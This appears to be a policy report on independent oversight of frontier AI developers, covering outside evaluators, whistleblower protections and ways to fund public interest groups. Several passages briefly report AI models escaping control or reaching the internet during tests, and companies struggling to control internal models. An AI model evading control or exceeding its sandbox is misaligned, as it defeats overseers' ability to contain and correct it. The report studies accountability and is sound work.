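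In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot lawfully remove its supervisors, Anthropic could end the arrangement because it is voluntary. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to the pledge by arguing that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

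METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. It publicly criticised Anthropic's work in May and received much deeper access in August, so criticising a developer does not always end the relationship. But METR is unusually well known, and people would notice if Anthropic shut it out. A developer could quietly decline to rehire a smaller evaluator, and the public might never learn why.

Evaluators that work with several developers depend less on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If every evaluator also published its terms, and developers promised access for a fixed period that they could not cut short, outsiders could see which developers had demanded a veto or withdrawn an invitation.

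### Government institutes and duties to admit outsiders

Government institutes have some advantages over private evaluators, including public funding and staff who can draw on classified weapons knowledge that a nonprofit normally cannot see. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its US counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements in August 2024 to test major OpenAI and Anthropic models before and after release.

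Both institutes began with voluntary access to models and no power to demand it. A developer would probably be more reluctant to offend a government than a nonprofit, but governments also want AI companies to invest in their countries, which gives an institute a reason to be discreet. The UK institute has still published bad news, including an incident during its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Private evaluators can also share their expertise with governments. METR, for example, works with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office.

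Few laws require developers to give outside evaluators or auditors access, and SB 53 does not. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In Europe, companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice promise external evaluations of their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to admit outsiders. It lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but the Commission decides when to do this and whom to appoint.

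### The case for limits, and some replies

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. A thief could deceive or bribe anyone who can reach a model's weights, so each additional person with access adds risk. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way around a safeguard. Wijk and colleagues themselves left out some search terms that named third-party services not yet publicly linked to the attack.

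Trade secrets are a harder case. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting the acceleration evidence is commercial, but the redaction could also protect the public, since a rival that copied faster research methods might reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would help a rival and how much was merely embarrassing.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on company premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or use AI tools to summarise data they are not allowed to see. The public could receive a redacted report, while the board and, in some cases, the regulator received the full one. The regulator should normally receive the full report, because officials could then challenge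 redactions that protect only the company's reputation.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that secure access for evaluators is not enough, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. (Cotra took part in the OpenAI investigation but was writing in a personal capacity.) An accountant can inspect private books and publish a short opinion because accountants agree on the rules. An evaluator's opinion about misalignment depends much more on individual judgement, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes and develop better methods.

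Brundage and colleagues are right that some evidence must stay private, but Cotra's argument is a reason to be cautious about verdicts that readers cannot check. After the 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato defended OpenAI's right to review the report, partly on the grounds that METR had not intended it as formal oversight. That defence weakens as developers and governments come to rely on evaluators to check safety commitments.

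Speed is another practical problem. An eleven-week assessment may finish after the company has released a better model, and a developer will resist waiting that long for each release. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance periodically and monitoring models continuously. Each finding would apply only under stated conditions and would expire when they changed. Under that rule, METR's October agreement that the risk was low would lapse once Anthropic had a much more capable model.

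### Protecting testers who were not invited

Some researchers test public models without an invitation, looking for ways around their safeguards. Most developers' terms of use forbid this, and a company can close the researchers' accounts. In the United States, a tester who goes further might also face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under that act, but companies can still sue.

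Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test in good faith and follow agreed practices. Lawmakers could limit lawsuits, while developers could promise not to close a tester's account for responsible research. This would help researchers who cannot get an invitation, or who would refuse one that gave the developer a veto. It would not give them access to internal documents or unreleased models.

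A safe harbour for testers should have conditions, because testing can cause harm. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. A safe harbour should require testers to isolate dangerous experiments and report serious flaws promptly, and it should still allow anyone whose systems they damage to seek compensation.

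## Whistleblowers inside AI companies

Employees can see much of what an evaluator has to negotiate access to. They may know which tests the company skipped, which alarms staff ignored and what managers said before a release. An employee is a whistleblower if they disclose a danger or wrongdoing to someone who might be able to act on it, such as a regulator, a journalist or a manager inside the company.

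Leaking means passing on confidential information without permission, and that information may be only a launch date. People who resign in protest may not disclose anything. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, his public letter warned that the world was in peril but did not accuse the company of a specific violation. Internal dissent means arguing against a decision through the usual channels. Most whistleblower laws cover some of it, such as telling a manager about a suspected violation.

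In practice, people disagree about whether an employee was whistleblowing or leaking. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that a memo he had sent to the board about weak security was a major reason he was fired. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his firing.

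Many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, which is a problem in a field with few laws. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggested in 2025 that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of reports. Even under SB 53, a developer can take a serious risk that its framework does not mention.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

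The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. It also removed the terms from its standard exit paperwork.

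In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements to prevent criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Reports to that organisation would have given an outside group some of the information that tripartism requires.

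In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from contacting federal officials. OpenAI replied that its policy protected staff's right to do so. In October, it published a policy on raising concerns. Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and promised not to enforce those terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

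Press coverage led OpenAI to change its agreements before any court or regulator required it to. California's SB 53 has since reduced this reliance on journalists. The law bars developers from using a contract or policy to stop employees from making the reports it protects, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). But it covers reports to officials and managers, so a ban on speaking to the press could still deter a former employee.

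### What the laws protect

Whistleblower laws mainly forbid retaliation, such as firing or demoting someone for making a report. The table compares the rules in California, New York and the EU with a bill in the US Congress.

| | California | New York | EU | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees | Employees and individual contractors | Employees, contractors, shareholders, suppliers' staff and others | Employees and contractors |
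| What they can report | Violations of law; for some staff, catastrophic risks | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to the public | Breaches of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | Violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | Managers and authorities | Managers and public bodies | The company, authorities or, in some cases, the public | Managers, authorities and Congress |
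| Main remedies | Damages and court orders | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | Full compensation and court orders | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

#### California and New York

Any employee in California can report a suspected violation of SB 53, such as a developer breaking its own framework. Only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve breaking the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this group might include everyone who works on information security or just a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

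The danger must also be very large. An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the state in late May 2026, when staff first noticed agents reaching the internet, would have needed either to suspect a violation of law or to have reasonable cause to fear harm above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Few people could have made the case for harm on that scale before the attack on Hugging Face, and it would not have been easy afterwards.

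Contractors lost their whistleblower protection late in SB 53's passage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This is a serious gap, because developers often use contractors to test models and look for ways around the models' safeguards. New York's general whistleblower law covers individual contractors and sets no minimum number of victims, so in this respect it protects them better than SB 53 does, even though SB 53 was written with AI companies in mind.

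SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the employee monthly and share reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. But if only a few people can use the channel, the company may be able to guess who wrote a report, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the writer.

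California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, or 0.002% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Lawsuits by employees are a stronger deterrent. Once employees show that their whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have done the same thing without it. Courts can also award legal fees to employees who win.

#### The European Union

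Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), courts presume retaliation when an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work. The employee does not have to prove that the report led to the harm, and the company must justify what it did. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report, which matters in an industry where couples often work for the same company or for rivals.

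A whistleblower in the EU can go public if, for example, the public faces imminent danger or an authority may be colluding with the company. None of the three American measures in the table has a similar exception. The EU exception directly addresses regulatory capture, since an employee who thinks the regulator is protecting the developer can go public instead of continuing to report to that regulator.

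The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the AI Office should say within 14 working days whether it can handle a case and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The directive's protection against retaliation did not extend to reports about the AI Act in general until 2 August 2026, so whistleblowers had to rely mainly on confidentiality for the channel's first eight months.

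#### The bill in Congress

No American federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who warn about AI risks. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved past referral to a committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of getting the protections to a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

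The act would cover dangers to public safety, public health or national security even if nobody had broken a law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but list several gaps. The bill does not mention unvested equity, often a large part of an AI researcher's pay, or the visas on which many foreign researchers depend. It also leaves out violations of state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 might have to rely on California's protections alone.

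Gitau and colleagues work with the AI Whistleblower Initiative, as do Sayidali's co-authors. The group supports insiders and campaigns for stronger laws, so these researchers have an interest in finding gaps. But anyone can check most of the gaps they report against the text of the bill.

### A contractor and a skipped test

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. A manager cancels one of the tests to keep a release on schedule. No statute requires that test, and the developer's framework does not promise it. The contractor has seen worrying results from an earlier version and wants to tell the authorities.

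In California, SB 53 does not protect a contractor who reports a danger, unless a court decides that the contractor was really an employee. An employee on the same team might be protected, but only if their job includes managing such risks and they have good reason to think the danger is catastrophic. If the developer promised a test in its framework and did not run it, any employee could report the broken promise, but the contractor would still have no protection.

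In New York the contractor could report a substantial and specific danger to the public, but would normally have to try to tell the company first. A skipped test shows only that nobody knows whether the new model is safe, so the report would depend heavily on the earlier results.

A contractor in Paris could report a skipped test to the AI Office. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models but does not list every test, so skipping an important one might breach that duty or defeat its purpose. The contractor would need only reasonable grounds to believe that it did, even if the AI Office later disagreed. A contractor in San Francisco could probably use the same channel, but European law might not stop a Californian company from ending the contract.

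The proposed federal act would cover the contractor anywhere in the United States. But the contractor would have to reasonably believe that the developer had failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, and the developer could cite another test as its response. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete that phrase. They also warn that the act would not protect an outside evaluator's staff against the developer whose model they are testing, so the same tester could lose protection by working for METR instead of contracting directly with the developer.

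None of the American measures would protect the contractor if they took the evidence to a public interest group. This is the largest gap for tripartism. If lawmakers let an approved group enforce SB 53, they should also let insiders report hidden violations to it, and hold the group to the same confidentiality rules as the Attorney General's staff.

### What insiders have said

Some insiders have spoken under their own names. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had long periods when security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal its most advanced models. In October 2025 Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, wrote in the *New York Times* that the company should publish evidence for its claim to have reduced ChatGPT's risks to users' mental health. Saunders described a specific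 weakness that an investigator could check. Adler mostly made an argument, which his former job made more credible.

Sayidali and colleagues describe how, in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a planned product and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her objections played no part. She denies the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but even if OpenAI's account is true, the firing may discourage other employees from speaking up.

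Anonymous reports are harder to assess. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to its sources, these models are much more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have struggled to control them in tests. Some of the employees expect to find a solution, while others want to stop training.

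The report does not show how many employees hold this view or what happened in the tests. But METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring and California's allegations against OpenAI make the report more plausible. The companies' replies to Axios also fit some of the employees' worries. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. A regulator should treat the report as a reason to ask for the test results rather than as proof that the models are unsafe.

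These employees took a considerable risk if they spoke without permission. SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press, even about an imminent catastrophe.

### Whether rewards would help

Some American laws pay whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large companies, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees revealed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, but only 14% in other industries. The economists found no evidence that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

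Legal protection seemed to help much less. The share of frauds that employees revealed did not rise after Congress strengthened their job protection in 2002, although there were few later cases. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

This is good evidence that money matters, but rewards are not the only difference between health care and other industries. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, and fraud is easier to recognise than an inadequate safety test.

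A reward based on penalties would not work well under SB 53. If California paid 30% of the penalty, the highest share under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower could get at most $300,000 for one violation, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, and 1% of that would be €6 million. But the directive does not require rewards, and someone who reported a lawful danger would get nothing because there would be no fine. Compensating whistleblowers for lost pay and equity would help them whether or not the company broke the law. It would also give them less reason to exaggerate than a reward would.

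### The costs of speaking up

A whistleblower's report may contain trade secrets or instructions for getting around a model's safeguards. The EU directive allows whistleblowers to disclose trade secrets when necessary to reveal a breach, but authorities may use them only to follow up the report. California has no equivalent confidentiality rule for reports to the Attorney General, according to LawAI. Adding one would protect both the employee and the developer.

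Insiders can also be wrong. An employee may see that one team skipped a test without knowing that another team ran it. The laws protect honest mistakes, which is necessary because few people would report anything if they had to be certain. The EU directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report something false. A mistaken confidential report also does less damage than a mistaken newspaper story, which is a good reason to give employees an official channel they trust.

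The effect on trust inside companies is harder to measure. Managers who fear disclosures may share test results with fewer people or avoid writing down their doubts, leaving fewer employees able to spot a problem. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report first to make the dismissal look like retaliation. The European presumption of retaliation makes this tactic more attractive, although a company that keeps proper records should be able to justify its decision.

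## Who pays for independent oversight

A public interest group that received a whistleblower's documents would have to pay people who could understand them. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite want the state to give weaker parties funding as well as legal rights. A group overseeing frontier AI developers would need both engineers and lawyers, and enough computing power to repeat a developer's tests.

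Whoever provides this money may also be able to take it away. The table compares five sources.

| Source | Who pays | Who chooses the recipient | Who can stop payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Donors |
| Review fee | Developer under review | That developer | That developer |
| Government grant | Taxpayers | Officials | Government or legislature |
| Intervenor compensation | Regulated firms, then usually their customers | Regulator, from groups that apply | Regulator, claim by claim |
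| Industry levy | All firms above some size | Regulator or independent board | Legislature |

### What evaluators and raters live on

Most organisations that assess AI models are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR relies on donations and says it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools large gifts from several donors. Apollo Research has taken both grants and fees from developers.

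METR and Apollo are both small evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute reported having more than 100 technical staff and receiving £66 million a year from the government.

Safety raters need less money because they mostly read public documents. SaferAI depends mainly on grants. The Future of Life Institute's largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The institute valued his 2021 gift at about $665 million, which leaves it with less need to raise funds than most nonprofits. But some of its other backers have ties to companies it grades. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave $10 million in 2015, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. These ties do not seem to explain the grades,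 since xAI got an F in the latest index and other raters also put Anthropic first.

### Paying auditors from a pool in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Gujarat required yearly outside audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. The fee was often too low to cover proper measurements.

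Working with the regulator, the economists randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system. In the other, the economists assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks more closely.

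Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people.

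The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This is unusually strong evidence because the economists assigned plants to the new system at random. But they changed several things together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pooled payment alone. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

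### What carries over to AI

AI developers choose their evaluators much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they review may end up "rubber stamping" them. Paying auditors from a central fund would remove the incentive to please those companies, and back-checks would give auditors a reason to be accurate.

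Suppose an evaluator gains *g* by softening a report and loses *L* if a second team catches it. If the second team checks a share *b* of all reports and spots every softened report it checks, the evaluator does better by being honest when *bL* > *g*. An evaluator that would gain $200,000 in repeat business and could lose $2 million in future work will be honest if the second team checks more than 10% of reports. If that team spots only half of the softened reports it checks, it has to check more than 20%.

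Back-checks would suit some AI evaluations well. A second team could run the same hacking test on the same model and compare the scores, as long as the developer kept that version available. Back-checks would be much less useful for judging whether a model is misaligned, because two honest teams could easily disagree.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same measurements, whereas AI evaluators are few and specialised. Apollo, for example, focuses on deception, and the nonprofit SecureBio on biological risks. A regulator might have only two or three qualified candidates for each subject.

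The biggest difference between Gujarat's audits and evaluations of AI developers is that the audits were compulsory and went to a regulator that could punish the plant. An AI developer can turn away an evaluator it dislikes, whoever is paying. A central fund would therefore achieve much more if the law also required developers to admit the evaluator the fund chose.

### How California pays public interest groups

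Public interest groups need money to argue a case as well as to measure risks. American utility regulators have decades of experience with intervenor compensation, which pays a group's costs if it contributes usefully to a regulator's decision. Nussberger (2025), in *Intervenor compensation*, counts almost 20 states that have authorised it, though some have never used it.

The largest programme belongs to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates what companies charge for electricity, gas, water and telephone services. To qualify, a group must represent customers, give notice early in the case and show "significant financial hardship". Under the state code, as reproduced by Public.Law, customers meet the hardship test if they cannot afford to take part without undue hardship. A group can also meet it if each member has too little at stake to justify the cost. This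 second test would suit AI oversight, where millions of people may each face a small risk.

The group claims its costs after the decision. A CPUC judge checks whether the group made a "substantial contribution", usually by offering evidence or arguments that the CPUC adopted at least in part. The CPUC can refuse to pay for work that duplicated another party's, and it compares the group's hourly rates with what similar lawyers and experts earn.

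Utilities pay intervenor compensation awards and recover the full amount from their customers, according to *State Approaches to Intervenor Compensation* (2021), a presentation from NARUC, the national association of utility regulators. The presentation put California's awards at $10 million to $15 million a year. The Utility Reform Network (TURN) receives the most by far. It requested $26.4 million between 2020 and early 2024 and received $24.8 million, according to an *OC Register* article quoted on TURN's website.

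### One award

In May 2026 the commission awarded TURN $289,380 for its work on a dispute with Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one of the state's largest utilities. PG&E wanted to raise its spending limits for connecting new customers by more than $3 billion over two years. It could later recover this spending through customers' bills. TURN argued that the company's forecasts assumed too much growth and included 4,660 projects that were unlikely to be finished in time. The commission agreed with TURN and raised the limits by only about $1.5 billion.

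TURN claimed about 490 hours of work, at rates from $100 an hour for a paralegal to $805 for a senior lawyer, plus time spent preparing the claim, billed at half rates. CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network for Substantial Contribution* (2026) approved the full amount and divided it among six utilities according to their revenue. CPUC's check of the claim was imperfect, since the decision's notes give $795 as the approved rate for the lawyer who was awarded $805.

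TURN told the commission that its work had supported more than $1.7 billion in reductions. The award was less than 0.02% of that amount. TURN conceded that the actual saving was uncertain because PG&E might not have spent up to the limit. The state's consumer advocate had also argued for lower limits.

Other groups do less well. In July, CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Small Business Utility Advocates for Substantial Contribution* (2026) awarded a small business group $52,567 of the $94,957.78 it claimed, or 55%.

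### Late payments and familiar faces

California law gives the commission 75 days to decide a claim, but TURN waited 195 days for a decision. The California State Auditor's 2013 audit, *California Public Utilities Commission*, found that the commission had missed the deadline on 94% of 336 claims over five years, 30% of them by more than six months. The auditor concluded that the awards were generally lawful and went to a broad range of groups, but that the commission had overpaid interest and could not show that it had verified the qualifications of the groups' lawyers and experts. Delays have continued, and in August 2026 some claims from October 2024 were still undecided, according to the commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026).

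Small groups suffer most from payment delays. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono et al., 2026) describes a group that waited an average of 30 months between the opening of a case and payment. Some groups borrow at 9 or 10% to cover the gap. Borrowing $100,000 at 9.5% for 30 months costs almost $24,000 in simple interest, and the interest the commission pays on late awards covers only a fraction of that. In AI oversight, a developer might also release several new models before a group was paid.

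Groups that can afford to wait therefore collect much of the money. Critics make a similar complaint about a separate California programme for insurance cases. Consumer Watchdog received 96.78% of that programme's payments in 2025 (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*). California's insurance commissioner has proposed changes to bring in a wider range of groups (Insurance Journal, *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says*, 2026). Concentration has some benefits, since experienced groups argue better cases, but rivals then find it harder to challenge and replace a group that performs badly.

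The most worrying feature for tripartism is that the regulator decides whether its critics get paid. A captured commission could deny funding to a troublesome group by finding that it had contributed little. Even an honest commission can discourage useful criticism if it pays only for arguments it accepts. Illinois originally paid groups only if its commission adopted one of their important recommendations. Few groups applied, and at the end of 2025 the state's fund still held more than $6 million, after paying out less than $500,000 that year. Illinois has since relaxed the test, so participation qualifies unless the commission finds it immaterial.

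Michigan handles both problems better. An independent five-member board awards grants before a case begins, and its members cannot have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to a group seeking money. Groups can collect up to 85% of a grant as they spend it and the rest after filing a final report. In 2024 the board gave about $2.1 million to five organisations. Its estimates of what customers saved are less convincing, because the board credits the same $124 million to two groups.

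### A federal programme that did not last

In 1975 Congress let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, pay groups to take part when the agency wrote new rules. A group could get money if it could not afford to take part and represented an interest the FTC would otherwise overlook. Congress limited these payments to a total of $1 million a year.

The FTC was then working on ambitious rules, including one on television advertising to children. Businesses complained that FTC staff gave the money to groups that already agreed with them. Congress restricted the programme in 1980 as part of a wider backlash against the FTC, the payments stopped soon afterwards, and in 1994 Congress repealed the FTC's power to make them. The complaint was reasonable, and an independent board like Michigan's might have resolved it, but no board could have protected the programme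 from a legislature that sympathised with the companies facing the new rules.

### Levies on an industry

A levy raises money from the whole industry, so no company pays its own reviewer directly. The board that oversees American companies' auditors raises most of its money this way, and its budget was about $400 million in 2025. Public companies pay in proportion to their stock market value, so they pay even in years when they lose money. Levies do not remove political risk. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate dropped that part.

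The EU charges the largest online platforms and search engines a yearly fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content. The European Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the companies mainly by number of users. It planned to collect about €45 million in the first year. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions setting them because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the fees stand for up to a year to give the Commission time to correct this.

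The Digital Services Act also caps each fee at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net profit in the previous year. A company that made a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that profitable companies had to cover more of the bill as a result.

### What a levy on developers would raise

A cap based on net income would be a serious flaw in a levy on frontier AI developers, because some have large revenues and even larger costs. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, a year in which it lost money. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a full year, so it can exceed what a growing company has earned.

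The table applies two formulas to a developer with $20 billion in revenue. The profits and losses are illustrative.

| Net income | Levy of 0.1% of revenue | Most the EU formula could collect |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion loss | $20 million | $0 |
| $1 billion profit | $20 million | $500,000 |
| $6 billion profit | $20 million | $3 million |

The 0.1% rate has a precedent in Washington state, which capped payments to public interest groups at 0.1% of a utility's revenue, with a maximum of $300,000 per utility. Without that maximum, the same rate applied to one developer with OpenAI's revenue would raise more each year than METR got from the Audacious Project in 2024. If each employee cost $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $20 million would pay for 50 people, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for METR.

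A contribution of 0.1% of revenue from one developer with $20 billion in revenue would not pay for a large public institute. The UK institute's funding of £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. To cover that, the developer would have to pay 0.44% of its revenue, or several developers with combined revenue of $88 billion could pay 0.1% each.

Charging developers according to revenue also has problems. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a levy on total revenue would charge it far more than OpenAI for similar work on AI. A levy on AI revenue alone would encourage Google to count AI sales as something else. Lawmakers could limit both problems by charging each developer a fixed amount plus a small share of its AI revenue.

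### A fund for AI oversight

Some money for AI oversight already comes from the industry as a whole. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists to create the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million for independent research. The companies contribute voluntarily and can stop. New York's RAISE Act is closer to a levy because it requires large developers to contribute, but the money will pay for state officials rather than outside evaluators or public interest groups.

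Brundage and colleagues mention several other possible sources of payment, including insurers, business customers and a pool that a regulator controls. They think insurers have good reason to want accurate assessments, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Given the results in Gujarat, that caution seems excessive on the question of who pays evaluators. A compulsory levy based on revenue would be better than letting developers pay the evaluators they choose.

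Public interest groups would need a separate share of the money, because evaluators would otherwise have a strong claim to all of it. California's method of paying groups for their contributions to formal decisions would not transfer easily, because no official holds a hearing to approve or reject a developer's safety framework under SB 53. Grants awarded in advance by an independent board would work without such hearings. They should last several years, so that a group would not have to reapply right after annoying a developer or the regulator. A tenth of a $20 million levy would provide $2 million a year, roughly what Michigan gives to groups that represent its utility customers.

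## Legal and reputational pressure on critics

One legal dispute can use up a small public interest group's budget for the year, even if grants and levies normally keep it running. OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project in 2025, a year before the group accused the company of breaking SB 53. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it can go to people who are not part of a lawsuit.

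### Retaliation or self-defence

The best-known form of legal pressure is the SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", in which a company sues a critic, often for defamation or breach of contract. The company does not need to win, because the critic may run out of money or withdraw the criticism first. A company can impose similar costs by subpoenaing a critic, without accusing them of anything. It can also complain about the critic to a regulator, publicly question the critic's funding or motives, or spend money to defeat politicians who share the critic's views. Some evaluators also fear losing access to the company, a less public penalty.

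Most of these tactics have legitimate uses. A company may sue over a damaging lie, and it may collect evidence to defend itself in court. Five questions help to tell self-defence from retaliation:

- Does the demand concern a real dispute?
- Does the company ask for much more than that dispute requires?
- Did the demand arrive while the critic was trying to influence a decision that mattered to the company?
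- What does it cost the critic, and could the company have got the information elsewhere?
- What did a court say about it?

No single answer is decisive. Some lawyers send broad demands to everyone, and bad timing can be a coincidence. But a demand that does badly on most of these questions is hard to defend, even if nobody meant to intimidate anyone.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. OpenAI filed counterclaims in April 2025, alleging that Musk had "made it his project to take down OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2025). In August, the judge ruled that Musk had to face the company's harassment claims (Malay Mail, 2025).

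OpenAI also wanted to know whether Musk was behind its other critics. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names seven nonprofits that received subpoenas: Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. All had criticised the restructuring or campaigned on AI policy.

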